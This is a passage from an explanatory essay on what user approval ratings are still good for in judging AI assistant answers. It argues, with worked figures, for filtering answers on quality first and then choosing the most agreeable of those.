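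### What approval is still good for

Users can tell whether an answer was clear, addressed their question and had a tone they could bear. They also notice errors about their own circumstances that an outside grader would miss. A renter, for example, will see at once that a suggestion to remortgage is a mistake. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models fixed specific problems significantly more often when they could see the user's feedback. A complaint that names a fault is therefore more useful than a thumbs-up, which could be a response to the advice, the way it was given or the good news it contained.

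Approval also matters because good advice can only help people who are willing to use it. The German brokerage's free recommendations did nothing for the many customers who never used them. An accurate assistant that is so blunt people stop consulting it may do less good than a slightly less accurate one that they like.

A company could respect both aims by checking quality first and using approval to choose among the answers that pass. In the earlier example, suppose that agreeableness and quality are unrelated, and that the company keeps the four best of the 16 answers on quality and then picks the most agreeable of those. Quality rises by 1.2 standard deviations and agreeableness by 1.0. Real quality grades would be less reliable, but even if their correlation with true quality were only 0.5, quality would still rise by 0.6 standard deviations, about three times as much as when the company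 chooses by users' ratings alone.
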